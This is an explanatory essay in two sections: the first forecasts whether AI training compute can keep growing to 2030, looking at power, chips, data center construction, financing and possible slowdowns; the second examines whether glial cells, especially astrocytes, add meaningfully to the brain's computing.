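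Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of computing only while leading developers take a larger share of it. They still have room to do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of what was running. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% within five years. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, so both are quickly using up the room to expand their share.

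The figure of 5 times a year is less certain for the most recent models, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they use. As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Electric power

In 2024, Epoch AI published a detailed study of the limits on AI training and expected power to be the first constraint. The study started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including its share of the servers, networks and cooling, so the system needed 27 megawatts.

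Epoch AI then considered a run 5,000 times larger, of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, in 2030. This run would need about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.

American power plants have a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts. Six gigawatts is a small part of that, but difficult to deliver to one place. In 2024, there were only plans to build sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By mid-2026, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for roughly a million homes. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would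 reach 6 gigawatts in the second half of 2028.

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites to draw on more than one regional grid. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 gigawatts this way by 2030, with a range of 2 to 45. Companies willing to build their own gas or solar plants could get more within three to five years, at a cost of around 40% of the price of the chips. That makes power mostly a problem of planning and money. According to a summary in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year without a crisis and expects chips and memory to run short instead.

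### Chips and memory

Supply is already tight. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April because the company did not have enough servers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft also spent less than analysts expected that quarter, partly because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

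In 2024, Epoch AI identified advanced packaging and the fast memory beside each AI chip as two manufacturing bottlenecks. It still expected that by 2030 manufacturers could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for a single training run. Its estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million, so chip supply could be anything from a serious constraint to hardly one at all.

Chip production has responded quickly to demand so far. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, about a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

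Manufacturers could expand this fast partly because AI chips used little of the available factory capacity. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's forecast of a slowdown estimated in 2025 that AI took up only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production. AI companies could therefore outbid makers of phones and laptops for the rest. After that, production can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories, and Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced factory takes four to five years to build.

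### Construction time

Data centers are faster to build than chip factories. Epoch AI finds that a site takes about 2.1 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. It dates the start from satellite images of land clearing or from local permits, and the end from the first evidence that the whole site can draw a gigawatt. The dates are approximate because permits and clear images arrive irregularly.

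These construction times make the near future fairly predictable, because a site that will be very large in early 2028 has probably been started already. From August 2024, the record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The planned sites suggest slower growth. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The largest planned for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million. That is about 2.5 times as much after 14 months, or a doubling every ten or eleven months.

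This evidence is limited because Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, so it may be missing a larger site, and because developers can connect several sites. But a single site growing seven-fold in two years would probably be visible by now.

### How long can a training run usefully last?

Longer runs have been a cheap way to increase training compute, as they need no extra chips. But a developer who starts earlier has to use older chips and older methods. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a run lasts L years and ends on a fixed date. The useful work it does is proportional to:

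L × e^(−gL)

The first part grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run starts with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 per year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, or about 4 together. That makes g about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6 to 14 months.

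If the recent trend continues, the largest training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If other trends continued, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could maintain the old rate only by adding chips faster. If algorithms improve faster than Epoch AI assumes, the best length is shorter and runs will reach it sooner.

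### Capital

Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to the technology news site The Information. At that price, the 6 gigawatts needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost $300 billion.

Until 2026, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their own businesses. According to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centers, in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion in cash. Capital spending had never exceeded operating cash flow in the data, which go back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left over. They have already cut share buybacks by 83%, so further cuts would save little.

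In June 2026, Epoch AI predicted that the companies' combined capital spending would overtake their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, would then turn negative. Capital spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. The forecast was right for the group, and two of the companies reached that point sooner than expected. The quarterly figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

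| Company | When the June forecast expected free cash flow to turn negative | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

One quarter's cash flow can be unrepresentative. Alphabet's would have been closer to balance if it had not paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. But 王 reports that S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow at six large companies to be negative in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

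Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still plan to spend more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

Financial analysts expect spending growth to slow. Estimates collected by FactSet (2026) in July put the five largest companies' spending at more than $690 billion in 2026 and more than $900 billion in 2028. Annual growth would fall from over 80% to about 14%. If performance per dollar keeps rising at its recent rate, the computing these companies buy would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. But analysts' earlier forecasts have been much too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The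 Next Web (2026).

Companies that run short of cash can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic did so. Anthropic's sales were running at less than $9 billion a year when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, but investors lent nearly $50 billion for it. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centers.

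Most of the lenders have some protection if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom will cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip loans, and Google gives similar support to the data centers. Lenders asked for 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't support, which would also be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The loans show that investors will pay for AI computing years before it earns anything. They also leave much of the risk with suppliers, who profit from selling more chips and could all be in trouble at once if demand fell.

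Share prices have since become less encouraging. On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, the worst day in their history, though Chittum attributes part of this to slower growth in search advertising. Microsoft's shares rose after its results, so investors were not rejecting AI spending in itself. The fall then spread, and technology stocks had their worst day in a year on November 5, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (Xinhua, 2026) reported another sell-off on December 4.

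The companies gave their latest spending plans in late October, before most of this happened. Their next results, in early 2027, will be the first real test of whether lower share prices lead them to build less.

### Political resistance

Governments and local residents could also slow construction. Some disputes are about who pays for the grid. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that when Amazon tried to buy up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant beside its data center in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the arrangement would let Amazon avoid shared costs. According to Reuters, investors worried in November 2026 that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

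So far this is a worry about future policy, and the companies' plans for 2027 do not show a retreat. Because data centers take about two years to build, limits on new sites would mainly affect computing due to open in 2029 or later, unless they also stopped work on sites already under construction.

### The case that growth can continue to 2030

The main argument for continued growth is that no physical constraint seems to bind before 2030. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by then:

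| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the training process | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays arise because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Considering all the constraints, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

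The forecast has held up well so far, as far as anyone can check. It assumed that training compute would grow fourfold each year. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth at that rate from its release in March 2023 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which is the estimate for Grok 4. Another 400-fold increase at the same pace would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. Gigawatt data centers have also arrived well before 2030. If Colossus 2 trained one model for three and a half months at 40% of its peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

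The study examined what was technically possible and largely left aside whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argued that investments of hundreds of billions of dollars could be worthwhile if AI automated a significant share of work, and that growth would probably continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

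That report expected AI developers' sales to triple each year, but Anthropic's have grown faster. Its annualized revenue rose about five-fold in the first five months of 2026, from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI. One company's growth over five months doesn't establish an industry trend, but it helps explain why lenders have been willing to finance data centers.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

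Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) accepts that computing will keep growing quickly for a few years and asks what happens when budgets can no longer rise. Nesov compares the systems that developers use to train their leading models:

- In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined speed of 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- In 2024, leading developers had systems of about 100,000 H100s, with a speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and a cost of $4 billion to $5 billion.
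- In 2026, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, with a speed of 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion.

Each year, training systems therefore become about 3.55 times as fast and cost about 2.35 times as much. If the trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, speed can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which he estimates increases by a factor of 1.4 a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

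Nesov's forecast that growth would still be rapid in 2026 looks accurate. In June, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would have the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by November 1, very close to Nesov's figure, and Colossus 2 has since passed that size. The forecast slowdown is not due until after 2028, so it is still untested, but the cloud companies' negative cash flow suggests that budgets are approaching the kind of limit Nesov described.

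One commenter on the essay argued that it exaggerates the slowdown. If companies spent less eagerly, Nvidia would have to cut its profit margins, and each dollar would buy more computing. Nesov replied that removing the margins would be a one-time saving of at most about 60% of a system's cost, which would bring the 2050 date forward by less than three years. The commenter also expected factories to keep increasing production by about 1.3 times a year and chips to improve by 1.2 times, for total growth of 1.56 times a year. At that rate, the next factor of 2,000 would take about 17 years instead of 22. Both expect growth to become much slower, but they disagree, mainly about how much extra production anyone would buy without larger budgets.

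In 2025, Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousand-fold expansion all at once, so they pay for one step, see what it earns, and decide on the next. Larger steps take longer. A developer can rent a few hundred chips immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year. On that estimate, OpenAI's stock of computing, then worth about $15 billion, would reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead of 2030.

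This slowdown has not appeared so far. When Epoch AI made the forecast, OpenAI's spending on computing was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and that has since risen to about 3. Epoch AI cited Hyperion as an example of a long wait, because it was due to reach its planned size in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to be the largest known site by January 2028. Most developers have not yet had to depend on new chip factories, and they may face longer waits when they do.

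By May 2026, Epoch AI had reached a view close to Nesov's. Once leading developers use most of the world's AI computing, quadrupling their computing each year would require total spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI called the growth of computing "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Two doublings would bring annual spending to $4 trillion, which only a much larger economy could support. Computing can therefore keep growing at the present rate beyond about 2029 only if AI first makes the economy grow much faster.

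### A slowdown without a stop

If computing grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log g years. The time depends heavily on which sources of growth remain:

| What continues | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The trend in training compute since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 |
| The same trend, but runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 1.8 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as the computing sold | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
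| Annual spending is flat and only performance per dollar grows | 1.49 times | 5.8 |

The last row uses the growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. The confidence interval around that rate gives a time of 4.5 to 7.5 years, which would be longer if chips began to improve more slowly.

If spending stayed flat, companies would still buy more computing every year. The total in use would at first grow faster than annual purchases, since new chips would add to those already running. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so the chips sold that year made up about two-thirds of it. If spending had then stayed the same, the next year's purchases would have been 1.49 times as powerful. The stock would have doubled that year and grown by about three-quarters the year after.

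Purchases of new computing would stop growing only if spending fell by a third every year, enough to cancel the improvement in chips. A crash in AI investment could cause that for a year or two, but for it to last a decade, companies would have to cut their spending by 98%.

A slowdown would still matter a great deal for distant goals. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing than developers have now, they would reach that amount in a little over 4 years at the present rate of growth in training compute, but in about 17 years if spending stayed flat.

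## Do the brain's glial cells mean that it computes more than we assume?

Glial cells probably add little to the brain's computing. The human brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each one computed as much as a neuron, the total would only double. Experiments since 2024 show that astrocytes, the type of glial cell most often proposed to take part in computing, can influence which memories last. But astrocytes respond slowly, and slow processes need few operations per second. Astrocytes could raise the total by many orders of magnitude only if each one contained an enormous internal network, and nobody has observed one.

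### How researchers counted the cells

Researchers usually estimate the number of cells in part of a brain by cutting it into thin slices, counting the cells in some of them under a microscope and scaling up the count. This is laborious for a whole human brain, where the density of cells varies greatly from place to place. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) avoided the problem by turning the brain into a uniform liquid.

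Their method, the isotropic fractionator, counts cells by counting nuclei, the compartments that hold a cell's DNA, because each cell has one. They used the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 who had died of causes unrelated to the brain. They hardened the tissue in preservative, divided it into the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum and the rest, and ground up each part in a detergent solution that broke the cells open but left the nuclei whole. They then shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, dyed the DNA, counted the nuclei in a small measured volume and scaled the result up to the full volume.

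To tell neurons from other cells, they added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in glial cells. They checked at least 500 nuclei from each sample and took the fraction that carried the antibody as the fraction of neurons. The work took four to six weeks per brain.

On average, the brains had 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells. The balance between the two differed widely from one part of the brain to another:

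| Part of the brain | Share of mass | Neurons (billion) | Other cells (billion) | Other cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with white matter | 82% | 16.3 | 60.8 | 3.76 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.23 |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | 0.7 | 7.7 | 11.35 |
| Whole brain | 100% | 86.1 | 84.6 | 0.99 |

The figure for the cortex includes its white matter, which is mostly long nerve fibers and the cells that insulate them. The gray matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, had only 1.48 other cells per neuron.

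Azevedo and colleagues suggest that these ratios mainly reflect neuron size. Glial cells are about equally dense everywhere, so a region with small, tightly packed neurons has few glial cells per neuron. The cerebellum has a low ratio because its neurons are tiny and extremely numerous.

The 84.6 billion other cells include glia, the cells that line blood vessels, and a few types of neuron that lack NeuN, so there must be fewer glial cells per neuron than the table shows. *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Glial Numbers Legend* (Verkhratsky and Butt, 2018) puts the number of glial cells at about 60 billion.

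The totals are reported more precisely than they are known. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculates that data from four brains give a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average number of neurons. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. But even the extremes of the two studies' confidence intervals, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of only 1.6, which hardly matters when estimates of how much the brain computes differ by many orders of magnitude.

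### Where the ten-to-one claim came from

For half a century, textbooks and scientific papers said that the brain had 100 billion neurons and a trillion glial cells. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that many publications repeated these figures without citing a source. In 2007, Herculano-Houzel and a colleague informally surveyed senior neuroscientists. Most believed the figures, but none could name the research behind them.

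The claim that the brain has ten glial cells per neuron doesn't fit earlier partial counts. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, has about 17 glial cells per neuron, but the cortex and cerebellum, which contain nearly all the neurons, have far lower ratios. For the average to reach ten, the rest of the brain would need almost a trillion glial cells, even though it makes up less than a tenth of the brain's mass.

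Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain*, reviewed 150 years of cell counting. They conclude that the original evidence from tissue slices had always supported a ratio of about one glial cell per neuron, with between 40 and 130 billion glial cells. Verkhratsky and Butt report that the first calculation of the ratio, in 1936, gave 1.5, and admit that they too repeated the ten-to-one claim in a 2007 textbook.

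Ben Barres, a leading glia researcher at Stanford University, did not accept the lower number. He told Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* that glia make up at least 80% of the brain's cells, which would be at least four for every neuron. He based this on changes in the amount of DNA in the developing brain, which is less direct evidence than a cell count. A different technique also supports Azevedo's results. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* reports counts from tissue slices of four Danish brains and finds that Azevedo's totals outside the cerebellum are within the normal range.

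The old figures nevertheless spread into writing about computing. *Deep Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Chips for Big Data Analysis* (2016) states that glia make up 60% of the nervous system in rodents, 80% in chimpanzees and 90% in humans, and links this increase to intelligence. *A New Computational Model for Astrocytes and Their Role in Biologically Realistic Neural Networks* (2018) argues that astrocytes are important partly because glia are "up to 50 times more numerous than neurons".

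### Does having more cells mean more computing?

With equal numbers of glial cells and neurons, the brain's computing would double if each glial cell computed as much as a neuron. Machines would then match the brain about two years later, if computing power doubles every two years. Even ten glial cells per neuron would have raised the total only 11-fold, or about one order of magnitude. No count of cells could produce the gap of ten orders of magnitude that a minority at the 1992 workshop suspected.

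Simple estimates of the brain's computing are also based on signals at synapses, not on the number of cells. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates in *Scale of the Human Brain* that the brain has between 1.8 × 10¹⁴ and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 per neuron. With so many synapses, one extra operation per glial cell would make no noticeable difference to the total. Glia would noticeably change such estimates only if they processed information at the synapses or did something much more elaborate inside each cell.

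The ratio of glial cells to neurons is a poor measure of intelligence. It is about 0.4 in the cortex of a rat and about 1.4 in a human's, according to the review *Human astrocytes*. Such comparisons between species have seemed to show that glia contribute to intelligence. But Verkhratsky and Butt give ratios of between 4 and 8 for elephants and fin whales, and 1.3 for one cluster of nerve cells in the great ramshorn snail. Within the human brain, the ratio is high in the brainstem, which controls basic functions such as breathing. These differences are easier to explain if larger neurons need more glial cells to support them.

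A better argument is based on the size and connections of individual human astrocytes. According to the 2016 paper on neuromorphic chips, a human astrocyte has 27 times the volume of a mouse's and may contact up to two million synapses, compared with 20,000 to 120,000 for a rodent's.

In 2013, Xiaoning Han and colleagues tested whether such differences affect learning by transplanting human glial progenitor cells, which can develop into astrocytes, into newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned several tasks faster than mice that had received mouse cells. This is good evidence that human glia can improve learning, at least in mice. But the transplanted cells made it easier for the mice's own synapses to strengthen, so the extra learning may have taken place in the neurons.

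### What the different types of glia do

Most glial cells are poor candidates for computing. Butt and Verkhratsky (2018), in *Neuroglia*, describe three main types in the brain:

- Oligodendrocytes wrap nerve fibers in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes electrical signals travel faster.
- Microglia are the brain's immune cells. They respond to infection and injury and clear away debris.
- Astrocytes keep conditions around the neurons stable so that synapses can work. Among other things, they remove used neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals across synapses) and help to control blood flow.

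Oligodendrocytes are the most common glial cells. Verkhratsky and Butt estimate that they make up 40% to 60% of glia, and astrocytes 20% to 40%. *The ubiquitin proteasome system in glia and its role in neurodegenerative diseases* cites a count of male brains in which only 17% of glia were astrocytes. If there are 60 billion glial cells, 10 to 24 billion of them are astrocytes by these estimates, so the brain has several times as many neurons as astrocytes.

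Insulation affects computing by determining when signals arrive, but a model that includes the right delay for each nerve fiber doesn't need to simulate the cells that provide the insulation. The case that glial cells add computation therefore depends mainly on astrocytes.

### How astrocytes respond to neurons

An astrocyte has a central body and a great many fine branches, which wrap around nearby synapses. Since 1999, neuroscientists have used the term "tripartite synapse" for the combination of the neuron that sends a signal, the neuron that receives it and the astrocyte branch beside them. In the standard account, an astrocyte takes part in the following way:

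1. The sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter, and some of it reaches receptors on the astrocyte branch.
2. The receptors set off chemical reactions that raise the amount of free calcium inside the branch.
3. The calcium may stay near that synapse or spread to other branches and into the cell body.
4. The calcium triggers further reactions, and the astrocyte may release chemicals of its own, known as gliotransmitters.
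5. These chemicals strengthen or weaken the signals that cross the synapse.

Researchers widely agree that astrocytes detect neurotransmitters and respond with calcium signals, but they have argued for decades about whether astrocytes then release transmitters in a healthy brain. In 2018, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposing reviews of the evidence. Todd Fiacco and Ken McCarthy argued that the release seen in experiments came from artificial methods, such as stimulating astrocytes much more strongly than neurons would. They also pointed to mice that lack a protein astrocytes need for most of their calcium signals. If those signals controlled synapses, the synapses should have worked differently in these mice, but in many tests the synapses worked normally.

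Iaroslav Savtchouk and Andrea Volterra defended gliotransmission. One of their main arguments was that the altered mice still have some calcium signals, especially in the fine branches close to synapses. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Roberta de Ceglia, Volterra and colleagues found that only a small group of astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, had the molecular machinery to release the transmitter glutamate. This may help explain why results have conflicted, because whether an experiment detects release could depend on which astrocytes the researchers study.

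Even if astrocytes seldom release transmitters, they can still influence neurons by changing how quickly they clear a transmitter from the synapse, how much fuel they supply, or which proteins they secrete. Most of these effects are slower, so they matter less for the brain's moment-to-moment calculations.

### Experiments on behavior and memory

In 2019, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues published one of the clearest examples of glial cells computing something. They placed young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming no longer appeared to move them forward. The fish first swam harder and then gave up for a while. During the failed attempts, calcium built up in glial cells until the fish stopped swimming. Disabling these cells made the fish less likely to give up, and activating them artificially made the fish stop.

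The glial cells were in effect adding up failures and stopping the behavior once the total was high enough. This is a real computation, but a computer could imitate it with very little processing, by keeping a running total and updating it a few times a second.

Memory research has concentrated on whether astrocytes take part in engrams, the groups of cells that change when an animal learns something and become active again when it remembers. Williamson, Kwon and colleagues studied astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus. *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry*, a 2025 review, describes their method. They altered mice so that an astrocyte made a red fluorescent protein if it switched on the gene *Fos*, which cells often do after strong activity. They then gave the mice electric shocks in a particular cage to teach them to fear it. The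 astrocytes that turned red had stronger and longer calcium signals than before, and were more likely to interact with neurons from the engram.

Learning switched on *Fos* in only about 2% to 4% of hippocampal astrocytes, according to another 2025 review, *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*. When researchers later activated these astrocytes, the mice recalled the fear even outside the original cage. Deleting *Fos* from astrocytes impaired learning and recall. The review also describes a similar experiment in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Researchers used light to label the astrocytes that were active while mice sought a reward. Activating those astrocytes again made the mice seek the reward without any external cue.

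These results show that a small group of astrocytes can set off a particular memory or behavior, but not that the astrocytes contain the memory. Activating the hippocampal astrocytes also reactivated the engram neurons, so the details of the memory may be stored in the connections between neurons, with the astrocytes acting as a switch.

*The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a separate role. The researchers studied what happens after a mouse recalls a memory, when the memory is temporarily unstable and must stabilize again to last. In *Beyond neurons*, a commentary on the research, Bakr and Salama (2026) point out that the activity of engram neurons does not fully explain why some memories last and others fade.

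The researchers let mice get used to a cage for three days and then gave them three shocks in it. A day later, they returned some of the mice to the cage, and these mice froze in fear. The researchers labeled astrocytes that had switched on *Fos*, imaged whole brains, and counted the labeled cells in 677 regions. The count was only slightly higher than usual after the shocks, but much higher after the mice recalled them, especially in the amygdala, a region important for fear.

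The delay seems to come from a slow change in the astrocytes. Over the day after the shocks, they made roughly twice as much messenger RNA for one receptor for noradrenaline, a chemical the brain releases during stress and arousal. This made them more sensitive to the noradrenaline released during recall. They switched on *Fos* in large numbers only when this noradrenaline arrived while nearby neurons were active. When the researchers artificially activated only the noradrenaline-releasing neurons or only the neurons in the amygdala, few astrocytes responded, but activating both had a large effect.

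To test whether the astrocytes affect memory, the researchers used a protein fragment to block part of the signaling in astrocytes that had responded to the first recall. Mice with the fragment froze less when they returned to the cage again, while mice with an inactive version continued to freeze. The researchers also gave astrocytes in another group of mice extra noradrenaline receptors. After a single shock, these mice remembered normally at the first recall but showed more fear at the second. After three shocks, they also became more afraid of a harmless cage, as if the memory had become too strong and less precise.

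Interfering with the astrocytes changed later recall but not the first recall. Dewa and colleagues therefore doubt that these astrocytes store the experience itself. They suggest that the cells mark a recent experience for a day or more, so that the brain can strengthen the memory if something similar happens again.

Their study also suggests another explanation for the hippocampal results. In mice that were not already used to the cage, many hippocampal astrocytes switched on *Fos* after the shocks. Dewa and colleagues think these cells were probably responding to the unfamiliar place. An experiment that combines a new cage with a shock could therefore label astrocytes that react to novelty as well as any that react to learning. *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory*, another 2025 review, treats the existence of engrams made of astrocytes as a question researchers have only begun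 to explore.

All of these experiments are also hard to interpret because neurons depend on astrocytes to stay healthy. For example, a 2011 study found that animals cannot form long-term memories unless astrocytes supply neurons with lactate, a fuel, but supplying fuel is not computation. Experiments that activate specific astrocytes, or that affect only later recall, are more informative because a general failure of support would not easily explain their results.

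### A model in which astrocytes store memories

If astrocytes did store memories, they might in theory hold a great many. *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) describes a mathematical model of how they could do so.

They start with a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each of N neurons connects to all the others. Each memory is a pattern of activity across the neurons, which the network stores by strengthening the synapses between neurons that are active together. If the network starts from a damaged version of a stored pattern, its neurons influence one another until it settles into the complete version. The number of patterns the network can store grows in proportion to N.

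Kozachkov and colleagues add an astrocyte with a branch at every synapse. The branches influence one another, for example by passing calcium through the cell. When the system settles, the strength of the synapse between neurons i and j is:

gᵢⱼ = sum over all k and l of Tᵢⱼₖₗ × φₖ × φₗ

Here φₖ is the activity of neuron k, and Tᵢⱼₖₗ is the strength of the influence between the branch at synapse i–j and the branch at synapse k–l. In this model, the strength of a synapse depends on the activity of all the other neurons, whereas in an ordinary Hopfield network it is fixed while the network recalls a memory.

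The memories are stored in the numbers T. If ξᵢ is the activity of neuron i in one memory, then:

Tᵢⱼₖₗ = sum over all memories of ξᵢ × ξⱼ × ξₖ × ξₗ

An ordinary network records which pairs of neurons tend to be active together, while this one records which groups of four do. This lets it distinguish memories it would otherwise confuse, and the number of memories it can store grows in proportion to N³.

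Some of the improvement comes from having more parts. The model has N neurons, about N² synapses and about N² astrocyte branches, so the number of parts grows as N². But the number of memories grows as N³, so the number of memories per part grows in proportion to N. In an earlier design by Krotov and Hopfield, which reached a high capacity by adding neurons, the number of memories per part stayed constant as the network grew.

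The difficulty is that the branches need a huge number of connections. Storing K memories of N bits each takes about K × N adjustable numbers. If each of the N² branches has r connections to other branches, there are r × N² such numbers, so:

r = K / N

Suppose that N is 1,000, so the network has 1,000 neurons and a million synapses, about as many as a single astrocyte can contact. Ignoring constant factors, an ordinary Hopfield network of this size stores about 1,000 memories. The full model stores about a billion, but only if each of the astrocyte's million branches has a separately adjusted connection to every other branch. That makes 10¹² connections inside one astrocyte, so a few hundred such astrocytes would have more connections than the whole brain has synapses. If each branch connected to only ten others, the capacity would be about 10,000 memories.

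Kozachkov and colleagues say that future experiments will have to determine whether such detailed communication inside an astrocyte is possible. Simple diffusion seems unlikely to provide it, because calcium spreading from one branch would reach neighboring branches first. It is hard to see how the calcium could deliver a separately adjusted signal to each of a million destinations.

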